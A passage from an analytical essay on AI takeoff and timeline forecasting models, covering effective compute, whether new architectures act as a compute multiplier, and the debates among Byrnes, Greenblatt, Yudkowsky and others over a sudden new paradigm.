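where I is spending on software research and θ sets how productive that research is. If φ is positive, each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Users can also set a ceiling, in which case growth slows steadily as S approaches it. Doubling S doubles the effective compute of every chip already installed, while better hardware helps only with chips that companies have yet to buy.

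The share of tasks that AI can automate then depends on a single amount of effective compute, C. Between the point where further automation starts and the point where it is complete, the share is

f(C) = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log₁₀C − log₁₀T + Δ)/Δ

T is the effective compute at which AI can do every task, Δ is the number of orders of magnitude between the start of the gap and T, and f₀ is the share of tasks AI can already automate at the start. If T is 10^30 FLOP, Δ is 4 and f₀ is 10%, AI trained with 10^28 effective FLOP can do 55% of tasks, and each further tenfold increase adds 22.5 percentage points. An algorithm 100 times as efficient would raise that 10^28 to 10^30, so AI trained on the same chips could do every task.

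Takeoff models treat longer thinking as another multiplier on training compute. Suppose a 100-fold increase in thinking substitutes for a tenfold increase in training compute. If users can apply up to 100 times as much computation to an answer, the system counts as if its developer had trained it with ten times as much compute. Users can apply the extra computation only to difficult tasks, but the models use the same ratio for every task, even though longer thinking helps with some far more than others.

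Epoch AI acknowledges, among its model's limitations, that a single dimension of effective compute overlooks the difference between using less compute for what AI can already do and "breakthroughs that open entirely new capabilities". A new architecture might make new tasks possible while barely reducing the compute needed for old ones. Epoch AI considers the relationship between the two kinds of progress too poorly understood to model them separately, and says that AI could reach important thresholds earlier or later than its index would lead one to expect.

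The index also doesn't show how much of the effective compute comes from physical operations and how much from better algorithms. Epoch AI cites work suggesting that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. A run of 10^32 effective FLOP might use 10^29 physical operations and algorithms 1,000 times as efficient as the reference, or 10^32 physical operations and no better algorithms. Both runs have the same score, but the second might be impossible to carry out.

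An optional part of *GATE* allows for the possibility that progress stalls. Investors consider several curves for the share of tasks AI can do. The curves are identical at first, but all except one flatten out before full automation. Suppose investors assign a 20% probability to a curve that stops at 40% of tasks, 30% to one that stops at 70%, and 50% to one that reaches 100%. Once AI can do half of all tasks, they can rule out the first curve, and the probabilities of the other two rise to 37.5% and 62.5%.

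This captures the worry that progress under the current paradigm might plateau, and how that worry could hold back investment. However, the plateaus exist only in investors' beliefs. The true curve in this part of the model always reaches full automation, so AI never needs a new design to get past a plateau.

### Five tasks and a hundredfold gain

To see why the gap between the easiest and hardest tasks matters, suppose the economy consists of five equally important tasks. AI trained with existing algorithms needs 10^26 FLOP for the easiest and ten times as much for each task as for the one before, so the gap is 4 orders of magnitude. Now suppose a new design cuts the compute requirement 100-fold, either for all five tasks or for only some of them. The table gives the requirements as powers of ten.

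| Design | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing algorithms | 26 | 27 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 4 |
| 100-fold gain on every task | 24 | 25 | 26 | 27 | 28 | 4 |
| 100-fold gain on the three easiest | 24 | 25 | 26 | 29 | 30 | 6 |
| 100-fold gain on the two hardest | 26 | 27 | 28 | 27 | 28 | 2 |

Suppose compute starts at 10^24 and grows tenfold a year. With existing algorithms, automation starts in year 2 and finishes in year 6. The uniform gain makes everything happen two years earlier without changing the speed of takeoff. If only the easy tasks benefit, automation starts immediately but still finishes in year 6, because AI can do three of the five tasks by year 2 and no more until year 5. If only the hard tasks benefit, automation still starts in year 2 but takes only two years.

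Forecasters would struggle to tell which case they were in, because they can only measure the gain on tasks that the old design can do at least partly, and those will tend to resemble task 1 more than task 5. They would measure a 100-fold gain both when every task benefits, where the gap is 4, and when only the easy ones do, where it is 6. If only the hard tasks benefited, they might measure no gain and miss the advance that halves the length of takeoff.

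A user of *GATE* could enter the end points of each case by setting T to 10^28 or 10^30 and the gap to 2, 4 or 6. *GATE*'s straight line would still fit the third case badly, because automation would rise steadily through the three orders of magnitude where nothing happens. Epoch AI notes that the framework can accept any curve. But the curve stays fixed during a simulation, so it would not change when researchers discovered the new design.

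A new design could also change which tasks are hardest for AI. If it reduced the compute needed for task 5 alone by a factor of 100,000, that task would require 10^25 FLOP and become the first one AI could do. There would still be a gap between "20% of tasks" and "all tasks", but the 20% would be different work.

### Extending benchmark trends

More recent models rely less on comparisons with the brain and more on measured trends. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, released the AI Futures Model in December 2025. Like earlier models, it multiplies training compute by software efficiency. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

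The first version set the effective compute for this milestone by relating METR's past time horizons to effective compute and extending the trend to the horizon that the modellers thought an Automated Coder would need. They also expected each doubling of the horizon to be easier than the last. When Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, assumed a constant rate of doubling instead, his date for the milestone became five years later, 2034. When he also assumed the faster doublings of recent years, the date was 2030.

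Much of that recent acceleration may come from a new paradigm. Kokotajlo noticed that progress on horizons and other benchmarks had sped up since 2024, and thought this was plausibly because companies had begun scaling reinforcement learning. If so, the trend should slow again once reinforcement learning takes up most of the training budget. He also wondered whether to model new paradigms as a yearly chance that the trend's slope changes. That would be an alternative to the multiplier, but the model doesn't include it.

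The group instead adjusts the slope as new results come in. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for his colleague Eli Lifland. Together with other changes, this moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Revising the slope keeps the forecast close to the data but cannot predict the next change.

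In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to set the requirement. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the modellers prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, estimated that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and guessed that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

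All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. But all three extrapolate from the progress of language models, so their agreement is better evidence about how to extend current trends than about a new design. Most of the inputs are also the forecasters' own guesses, and they acknowledge they may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their views.

The same update acknowledges that effective compute has no meaning without a measure of capability, and that treating training compute as one number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". The model's website therefore now displays the Epoch Capabilities Index by default. But in the model, the index is a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute, set so that it is currently 161 and rising by 15 points a year. The model still measures capability on one dimension, so a design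 that was much better at coding but no better at anything else would have to be represented by a single number.

### Coding and research taste

The AI Futures Model includes two separate skills, coding and research taste. Research taste is the ability to choose promising directions, select experiments and learn from their results. An AI can speed up research by writing code faster or by wasting fewer experiments. The time from the Automated Coder to a superhuman AI researcher depends on how good the AI's research taste is when coding becomes fully automated.

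This is closer to a capability profile than a single score, but both skills still depend on the same effective compute. A better algorithm improves coding and taste together, in proportions that the modellers set in advance. If a new design improved taste but not coding, it would not directly bring the Automated Coder any sooner, but it would shorten the time from then to full automation of research. A user would have to change the taste curve by hand to represent this.

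In August, Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, took preliminary results on research taste as a reason to expect human-level coding sooner too. The results, from an outside group, suggested that Claude Opus 5 was on a par with expert humans in research taste, at least on tasks with checkable answers. His inference is sensible if the two skills rise together, as most benchmark scores do among language models, but the results are weak evidence about coding if recent training has favoured taste.

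Halstead also suggested that progress might come to depend on whether AI reasons soundly and does what its users intend. If these qualities improve more slowly than technical skill, and technical skill can't substitute for them, they would limit how much AI helps engineers, and its weakest area would matter more than its average performance.

Another setting controls how the difficulty of coding tasks is distributed. AI might become able to do nearly all of them at about the same level of capability, or it might manage most of them early and take much longer to manage a few difficult ones. This setting can narrow or widen the gaps between the five tasks, but it can't change their order because it still places them on a single scale of difficulty.

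### Shifting a curve or making it steeper

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, state the multiplier assumption in its simplest form:

Y = F(A × C)

In this model, METR's time horizon, Y, is a function F of effective compute, which is training compute, C, multiplied by A, the gain from better algorithms. A is assumed to grow through experiments, at a rate that depends on how much compute researchers use for them. Both the time horizon and the compute used for research and training grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Given that assumption, F has to be a power law to fit these trends, so a given percentage increase in effective compute always lengthens the horizon by the same percentage.

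They estimate the exponent at about 0.454, so ten times as much effective compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long, whether the increase comes from chips or ideas. At their estimated rate of algorithmic progress, 3.5-fold a year, the horizon would lengthen by about 77% a year without any extra training compute.

A new design can only raise A in this equation. One design might multiply effective compute by 100, while another has no advantage at first but doubles the exponent. The first makes the horizon 8.1 times as long at every scale. The second matches that after compute has grown 100-fold, and after another tenfold increase it makes the horizon 23 times as long. A forecaster who tested both on small models would choose the first, even though the second is better at large scale.

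Whitfill and his co-authors tested the constant exponent on two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, in which training compute varies but algorithms stay nearly the same within each family. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, after allowing each family and benchmark its own starting level. This rose to 95% when they corrected for models trained on too little or too much data for their size. The gains leveled off somewhat among the largest models, and the researchers don't consider the test decisive.

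The two families' similar slopes support treating the difference between their algorithms as a shift of the curve. But the families are closely related, since both are transformers trained on text at around the same time. LSTMs and transformers differ much more, and Gundlach and colleagues found in their experiments that the two had different exponents.

The derivation also assumes that the horizon grows steadily. Whitfill and colleagues used a doubling time of seven months, but the AI Futures Project put it at 4 to 4.5 months by April 2026. If research compute did not accelerate by a similar proportion, a constant exponent does not fit the newer data, and the move to reasoning models is an obvious possible cause.

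The takeoff models do allow one change of slope. A robustness check lets the exponent fall as compute grows, because of the levelling off among larger AI models. This covers diminishing returns within a paradigm, but a new paradigm could just as well raise the exponent.

Their main forecast combines this relationship with OpenAI's own spending projections, which imply slower growth in compute from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI would complete half of all month-long software tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and would complete 80% of them seven years later than it otherwise would. A design with a higher exponent would shorten both delays, and the reduction would be larger the longer compute kept growing.

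### Two units for the same progress

Even the size of an advance can become ambiguous once the slope changes. Forethought's work on how far and how fast AI software could improve without more chips mentions a paradigm shift that brings massive progress without a significant rise in effective compute. This confused one reader, who wrote that effective compute is by definition the compute the old paradigm would need for the same performance, so it must have risen if capabilities have. The reader suggested that the amount needed might be infinite.

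One author replied that the amount depends on which paradigm's units are used. If each doubling of compute in a new design raised capabilities as much as a 1,000-fold increase does today, two doublings would be a factor of 4 (0.6 orders of magnitude) in the new design's units, but a factor of a million (6 orders of magnitude) in the old ones. More than ten years of progress at the pace of 2020 to 2025 could then look like only a couple of orders of magnitude when measured in the new units.

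Both measurements are correct, but each must be compared with a different threshold. Suppose a takeoff model requires 10^30 FLOP in old units for full automation, and the new design matches the old one at 10^25 FLOP. After two doublings, the new design has used 4 × 10^25 FLOP and performs like the old one at 10^31, so it has passed the threshold. A forecaster who counted only the factor of 4 would think it was still 4.4 orders of magnitude short.

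The transformer is a milder example. Its advantage over the LSTM grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in training compute, so a tenfold increase for the transformer is equivalent to about a 24-fold increase for the LSTM. Each order of magnitude of transformer compute is therefore worth about 1.4 orders of magnitude of LSTM compute, compared with 10 in the imaginary design.

Mixing units can also produce a false prediction of runaway progress. In the AI Futures Model, better research taste alone is enough to make progress accelerate if m is greater than β. Here m is how many times research taste doubles with each doubling of effective compute, and β measures how much harder further doublings of software efficiency become. With Lifland's median settings in December 2025, each doubling of the research speed-up took 20% longer than the one before, so progress from taste alone slowed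 down. Such progress sped up in 38% of his simulations.

If m is 0.8 and β is 1 in today's units, progress slows. In the units of the imaginary design, each doubling corresponds to ten of today's, so m is 8 and β is 10. Progress still slows, because changing the units doesn't change what happens. But a modeller who measured m on the new design and kept β from the historical record would compare 8 with 1 and predict an explosion.

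If, as the reader suggests, no amount of compute would let the old paradigm catch up, a threshold measured in the old paradigm's compute is no use. The forecaster would have to set a new threshold from tests of the new design.

### Progress with a fixed supply of compute

Whether gains grow with compute matters most in a software intelligence explosion, a scenario where AI improves its own algorithms so fast that it transforms itself without additional chips. A modeller has to estimate how quickly algorithms would improve then, using data from years when compute was growing rapidly.

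Forethought argued in August 2026 that scale-dependent gains could lower or raise this estimate. It could be lower because past progress partly reflected larger training runs. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months when measured at the growing scale of developers' training runs, but only about every 13 months at a constant 10^18 FLOP. Without the transformer, progress at that constant scale would be far slower still. Both figures use the earlier and larger estimates by Gundlach and colleagues, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

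A model such as *GATE* would not predict this slowdown. In the model, software efficiency depends on research spending and past progress but not on the size of training runs. If chip purchases stopped and research spending continued, efficiency would keep growing at the rate a modeller had estimated while compute was expanding.

Whitfill and colleagues reach the opposite result through a different mechanism. They assume that compute for experiments limits research, so in their model algorithms improve ever more slowly once that compute stops growing. In the simplest case, where β in their equation is 1, efficiency rises by the same amount each year, so every doubling takes twice as long as the last. Their assumption therefore rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start. When they added human researchers as a second input, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of the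 time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

The two reasons for a slowdown are easy to confuse because both make past algorithmic progress follow compute. They have different implications for a company with a fixed number of chips. If a shortage of experiments limits progress, the company should reserve more chips for them. If the best algorithms help only in large training runs, it might do better to combine its chips in fewer, longer runs, even if that means running fewer experiments.

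The same facts can also support a higher estimate. Forethought imagines that each level of compute opens up a new pool of possible improvements. Researchers who stay at one level gradually exhaust its pool, but nobody knows how much improvement the next one offers. If an intelligence explosion began after training runs had reached 10^32 FLOP, it could draw on algorithms that are useless or undetectable at 10^27. Past rates of improvement would then be a poor guide and could be too low.

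In support, Forethought points to the gap between people and other primates, and adds that organising 10,000 people well probably brings larger gains than organising 10. These analogies make rich pools at higher levels of compute plausible, but they don't provide an estimate of how rich the pools are. The case for a lower estimate is at least based on measurements, though uncertain ones.

Large-scale experiments may also make good ideas easier to notice. If the transformer were still unknown, even a badly built one might now beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, and a good one would beat it by a factor of 1,000, so researchers would need little taste to see that it was better. Discovering an algorithm later can even make the jump larger, since one that would bring a 3-fold gain if found today might immediately bring a 100-fold gain if first found at a larger scale.

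All of this evidence is about prediction loss. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning on checkable problems probably also works better at scale, because a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce its successes. It acknowledges that nobody has measured how the gain from this kind of training varies with compute, as Gundlach and colleagues did for the transformer. This would be hard to measure because reinforcement learning follows several other training stages and its main benefit may be on tasks unlike those the model practised.

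The difference between the two rates affects proposals to limit training runs. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap them at 10^24 FLOP and also restrict research, partly because the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. After five years at that rate, a run at the cap would match a run of about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP with today's algorithms. With a doubling every 13 months, it would match one of about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a tenth as much. At the slower rate, a cap on compute would stay effective for longer without restrictions on research.

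*AI 2040*, a plan from the AI Futures Project, would let training runs grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought argues that such a plan would have trouble preventing the discovery of better algorithms if larger runs make them both more valuable and easier to spot.

In an explosion with fixed compute, it also takes time to put a discovery to use. Most improvements to training methods help only after a developer trains a model with them, which takes chips away from other work. The AI Futures Project added these training runs to its takeoff model in August 2026, which lowered the model's estimated chance of a very fast takeoff. A new paradigm might not speed up any research until a developer trains a new model from scratch.

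## Arguments over whether the next paradigm will act as a multiplier

Nobody can measure the compute-equivalent gain of a design that doesn't exist yet. Forecasters who treat the next paradigm as more of the usual algorithmic progress therefore rely on arguments about what it will be like, and so do their critics.

### Restating every gain as compute

Defenders of the multiplier can restate any new idea as the extra compute that old methods would have needed. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, explains the appeal of this argument in *Biological Anchors* (2022), his review of the dispute over Cotra's forecast. A program could in principle play Go by searching every possible continuation, so all later research on Go has only found ways to use less compute for something already possible. On this view, new ideas are just algorithmic progress, which Cotra's forecast already includes.

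Alexander also shows how silly this can get by imagining a Victorian scientist who forecasts space travel from trends in shipbuilding. The scientist argues that someone could always stand a ship on its end and climb it into space, so engineers are only trying to make ships more efficient than that.

The multiplier for Go is also absurdly large. A full-size board has roughly 10^170 legal positions, so a search that looked at each one once would take at least 10^170 operations. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero with less than 10^24 operations. The gain is therefore at least 10^146, or 146 years of progress at ten times a year. This is correct by the definition, but no forecaster could have predicted it from a trend. If the old method would stop improving before it reached the goal, there is no multiplier to predict.

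### Averages that include past breakthroughs

Describing a gain as a compute multiplier helps a forecaster only if the multiplier's size is roughly predictable. Those who defend this approach argue that it is, because past rates of progress already include earlier paradigm changes. Ho and colleagues' data on language models start in 2012, so their average rate covers the switch from LSTMs to transformers. If researchers keep finding changes of that size about as often as before, the average rate already accounts for the next one.

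But the average rests on very few large changes. In an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, summarised by MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the experiments, two changes accounted for 91% of the total gain. If changes of this size arrive at random, at an average rate of two every 11 years, the chance of none in the next five years is about 40%, and the chance of two or more is about 23%. The rate is also very uncertain. Two events in 11 years give a 90% interval from one every 31 years to one every 21 months, and only one of the two, the transformer, was a new design.

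Readers of the summary drew opposite conclusions from it. One thought AI that improved its own software would progress slowly without more hardware, because all but two of the changes had been small. Another asked what would happen after a third large change. The first reader answered that both large changes had modest effects when researchers introduced them, and that these effects grew with the size of training runs. Two cases are weak evidence for a pattern, but if the next paradigm follows it, forecasters will have some time to measure the effect before it matters much.

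The average may also mostly reflect the transformer's growing lead over the LSTM, which is a poor guide to the next paradigm. One reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* doubted that Ho and colleagues' method has this problem. After 2018 their data include models of many sizes from different years, so if later models did no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the method should show no progress. The reader conceded that the results are very noisy because compute and release date rise so closely together.

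An average that includes past paradigm changes may be a fair guide over several decades. Over five years, it will probably be too high if no new paradigm arrives and too low if one does.

### Yudkowsky's attack on compute-based dates

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks forecasts based on compute can't give a date for human-level AI. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argues with past forecasters in imaginary conversations, starting with the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988, Moravec estimated from the workings of the retina that the brain performs about 10^13 operations a second. He expected supercomputers to match this by about 2010 and predicted human-level AI around then.

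Yudkowsky's objection to Moravec, which also applies to Cotra, is that the compute an AI needs depends on how well its designers understand what they are building, and nobody can know that in advance. He accepts that people will probably build human-level AI eventually, since brains show that it is possible. But he thinks forecasters almost never get the timing of such inventions right. For example, some people foresaw nuclear weapons, but not that they would arrive in 1945.

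In the conversation about Cotra's forecast, a character who speaks for Open Philanthropy argues that a new paradigm could bring AI sooner than forecast, but that the first AI could also need far more compute than a brain because its designers understand so little. Yudkowsky's character partly agrees and makes the weaker claim that we can learn very little from comparisons with biology about when AI will arrive.

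Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique is aimed at assumptions Cotra does not make. She does not assume that current machine-learning methods will produce transformative AI. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of the specific weaknesses critics have raised, but still finds the method useful for setting a limit. If scaling up known methods would produce transformative AI by some date, a better method can only bring the date forward. Someone who expects AI sooner for other reasons need not change their mind.

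This is a good defence of using the multiplier to estimate a latest likely date, provided that the known methods would work at some affordable scale. It is a much weaker defence of using the multiplier in a takeoff model, which depends on the order in which AI will automate different kinds of work and how fast. A new paradigm could change both without changing the latest likely date.

Cotra forecast a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Astral Codex Ten reported in 2026 that most current forecasts fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Cotra's median now looks too late, as Yudkowsky expected. But forecasts moved earlier mostly because developers scaled up neural networks, much as Cotra had assumed, and got results faster than she expected. So far, no unforeseen design has made her forecast obsolete.

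### Byrnes's small and sudden successor

Steven Byrnes expects such a design. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he starts from the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he regards as one fairly uniform learning algorithm. The design of the whole brain has to fit in a genome of about 25,000 genes, and it changed little between chimpanzees and people. Yet it let people invent farming, science and rockets. Byrnes concludes that general intelligence has a fairly simple core, that language models lack it, and that researchers will probably find it in 5 to 25 years.

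He thinks the resulting AI will need very little compute. He guesses that training a system with human-level abilities from scratch would take less than a thousandth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4, or under about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Researchers with ten H100s, a common type of AI chip, could do about a quarter of that in two weeks. He estimates that tens of thousands of groups worldwide could afford the training once they knew the method.

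Byrnes suggests that a high-end gaming card might be enough to run an artificial version of the brain. One reader objected that the brain has around 100 trillion connections. Storing each as a single byte would take 100 terabytes, and such a card holds about 32 gigabytes. The objection is serious if an artificial version needs a stored number for every connection. Byrnes bases his guess on his own views about what the brain computes, so outsiders can't easily check it.

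Byrnes also expects the new design to need little training data. A language model gets most of its ability from imitating human text, which he thinks will keep it close to existing human knowledge. The new design would learn more like AlphaZero, from its own experience. He cites children in Nicaragua who created their own sign language when they had no grammatical language to copy. A reader replied that artificial agents had also invented simple languages in a 2017 experiment. But those agents learned by acting in a shared environment, so the experiment supports Byrnes's view that the training method matters.

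The forecast depends on his belief that language models will never do everything people can, such as founding a company and growing it to $1 billion in annual revenue without help. He doesn't argue for this belief in the essay and says that events will soon test it. Readers pointed out that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers could take language models beyond what people already know. Since then, language models have progressed rapidly on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, which makes it harder to defend the view that their abilities will level off early, though solving puzzles is still very different from running a company.

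If Byrnes is right, the new design's gain on some valuable work is undefined, and a takeoff model that extrapolates from language models is using the wrong trend.

He also expects the new design to improve extremely fast once it works. He thinks it will take at most two years, and perhaps 30 person-years of research, to get from the first impressive result to superintelligence. By superintelligence he means AI that can work things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He notes that *AI 2027* estimates millions of person-years for the same step.

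### Would a weaker version come first?

The usual reply is that new methods start weak and improve gradually, so forecasters have time to add them to existing trends. Yudkowsky argued about this in 2021 with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano thought their main disagreement was about what happens before superintelligence exists, because he expected somewhat weaker AI to transform the economy first.

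Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, applied the same reasoning to Byrnes's forecast. He argued that someone will find a less efficient version of a new design before anyone finds the most efficient one. Developers will probably combine the less efficient version with language models and run it on enormous computers, where it will first become useful. He expects a system trained on a much bigger cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. In that case, the new paradigm might change the existing trend without causing a sharp break in it.

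Byrnes answered that weaker versions will exist but won't attract much attention. Language models can already do so much that a new design will look impressive only when it does something they can't. He thinks its developers will be close to superintelligence by then, though progress could be gradual during the years of obscure work beforehand.

Another participant argued from evolution that the step should be longer. Evolution improves a brain one small change at a time, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it appeared. If there are 20 parts, researchers might find a few, build something impressive, and then need many years to find the rest. Someone else replied that people who copy a brain needn't follow evolution's order. An engineer who copies a steam engine piece by piece may see nothing move until the last piece is in place. Each argument could be right for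 some designs, and nobody knows which is right for the cortex.

Greenblatt also doubted that a simple design must be quick to develop. He thought a 30-page guide could explain most of how a modern language model works, yet such models took researchers many years to develop. He expected developers to train an early version of the new design on human text because that would make it useful sooner. Byrnes thought this would do more harm than good. People don't automatically repeat what they hear, and they can ask about anything they don't understand, so he expected that making a brain-like system copy text would interfere with its learning.

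### How much compute separates skilled from superhuman

Byrnes used AlphaZero to support his claim of a short final step. He argued that getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but getting it from there to far beyond any human takes little more. Greenblatt replied that chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range. From AlphaGo Zero's training, he estimated that each tenfold increase in compute raised the program's skill by 2 to 4 standard deviations among human Go players. At that rate, going from a skilled player to one well above the world champion would take about 30 to 300 times as much compute. He warned that such figures make progress look too fast, because they compare different points in a single training run.

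For AI in general, he expected a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute around the level of the best people. At that rate, the same 5.5 standard deviations would take nearly 40,000 times as much compute.

Even this need not slow Byrnes's scenario much. In the same discussion, one participant put the cost of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly what a human brain computes in a lifetime, at about $200,000 in 2025. If a system reaches the level of a skilled human with Byrnes's 2 × 10^22 FLOP, 300 times as much compute would cost about $4 million at that price, and 40,000 times as much would cost about $530 million. Large AI companies could afford either. So the disagreement depends more on how much compute the first useful version needs than on how quickly ability rises with compute.

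Greenblatt expects that version to be very wasteful, perhaps needing 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match the best experts. Researchers would then have to close that gap through algorithmic progress. This would take three years if algorithms became ten times as efficient each year, as Ho guesses. It would take almost seven years at the 2.8 times a year that Ho and colleagues estimated for language models, and about 26 years at Byrnes's 1.3 times a year for core learning algorithms. These rates come from language models, however, and Byrnes expects a design that needs little compute to improve faster because researchers can test ideas more quickly.

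### Does research soon reach a ceiling?

Greenblatt's objection led Byrnes to examine what algorithmic progress in language models had consisted of, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He was interested in a debate, older than language models, about how much researchers can improve efficiency on a given machine-learning problem. Some people think researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow. Others think thousands of person-years of small discoveries can improve efficiency by many orders of magnitude.

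Byrnes associates the first view with Christiano. In 2018 Christiano guessed that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the data, hardware and other technology of 2017, could nearly match that year's best results in about three years, or 60 person-years. The whole field took decades because it had to wait for faster computers and more data.

Christiano and Byrnes draw opposite conclusions from much the same idea, that if researchers soon reach the ceiling, progress mostly follows hardware, data and spending, which grow gradually. Byrnes makes an exception for paradigm shifts, which raise the ceiling. A new design would improve very quickly until it reached its own ceiling, which he thinks lies far above human ability. He notes that Christiano does not accept this exception.

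Byrnes thinks the history of language models supports the first view, because he attributes only a factor of about 10 to better core algorithms after the transformer. He calls this fairly weak evidence, and it is weaker still if he has underestimated the factor. The 44-fold gain that Hernandez and Brown measured in image classification over seven years suggests a longer series of improvements, but Byrnes says he did not examine that case.

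In a competition that began in May 2024, entrants try to train a small version of GPT-2 to the same loss as fast as possible. Contestants kept finding improvements, but with diminishing returns. According to one reader's analysis, summarised by Google's Gemini model, each doubling in the number of records cut the training time by about 43% at first, and by about 31% after roughly the twelfth record.

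Critics of *Foom & Doom 1* also pointed out that several newer architectures, such as Mamba and RWKV, match the transformer but don't clearly beat it. This could mean that no architecture can make language models much better than they are now. But these architectures also learn by predicting text, so the limit may come from that way of learning. Finding out which explanation is right would require a system that learns in a different way.

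### Will valuable work improve together?

Even a sudden jump could act as a multiplier if it raised all valuable abilities by a similar amount. There is some reason to expect this, since language models' scores on different tests mostly rise together and developers work on whatever customers will pay for. If a new design were good at writing software but poor at accounting, developers would have a strong reason to improve its accounting.

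Developers can't always do that quickly, though. Byrnes gives the example of an AI running a restaurant. In his experience, people who expect progress to come from language models imagine a project to collect emails and files from successful restaurant owners, or to build a simulated restaurant for training. Such projects may be slow and expensive, and for some jobs suitable data doesn't exist. Which jobs AI can do first therefore depends partly on where developers can get data.

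Byrnes expects his new design to learn a job as a person does, by reading about it and practising. One design could then cover almost all work, and its abilities would be much more even than a language model's. A reader replied that the distinction matters little because AI systems that can build their own training environments will also end up able to do the job. The reader seems right about the result, but the two routes could differ greatly in cost and speed.

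While the new design is still weak, it might change the order of automation instead. Byrnes suggests that early versions could find profitable uses in robotics. Language models have so far been more useful for writing and programming than for physical work, so a design that improved robots first would automate jobs that a forecaster had expected to be among the last automated. It would also do little to speed up AI research directly. A design that first improved the choice of experiments would speed up that research directly, even if both designs had the same average gain across all jobs.

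### What early measurements would show

Researchers could test much of this on small versions of a new design. They would train it at several sizes, compare it with the best current transformers on several tasks, and calculate a separate gain for each task. The table gives invented results for two tasks at 10^20, 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

| Gain in programming | Gain in unfamiliar games | What a forecaster could conclude |
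|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10 | One multiplier is enough |
| 3, 10, 30 | 3, 10, 30 | Both tasks share a gain, but it grows with compute |
| 1, 1, 1 | 100, 100, 100 | Each task needs its own forecast |
| 0.1, 1, 3 | 10, 1,000, no match | Old compute is no longer a usable unit for games |

Results like those in the first row would support the multiplier, especially if they also held on tasks the developers hadn't optimised for. Results like those in the second would support a modified version, in which forecasters use the new design's own scaling curve. Results like those in the other two rows would count against using any single multiplier. A test run only at 10^22 FLOP could not distinguish the first two rows, and a test on programming alone would miss the advance in the third.

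Byrnes and Greenblatt both expect the first versions of the next paradigm to be weak, so poor early results would not settle their dispute. A better test would begin when a new design first does valuable work that language models can't. Byrnes is wrong that the final step is short if the design is still well below the best experts after 300 times as much compute and hundreds of person-years of research. If a small group gets it past the best experts within months, using about 10^22 FLOP, Greenblatt is wrong that the first version will be large and inefficient.

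Greenblatt also expects that imitating human text would make an early brain-like system useful earlier, while Byrnes expects it to interfere with learning. Researchers could test this disagreement sooner, by training two copies of such a system with the same compute, one purely on its own experience and the other partly on imitating human text. If imitation helps, developers can build on what language models already do well, and the new paradigm is more likely to join the existing trend gradually.
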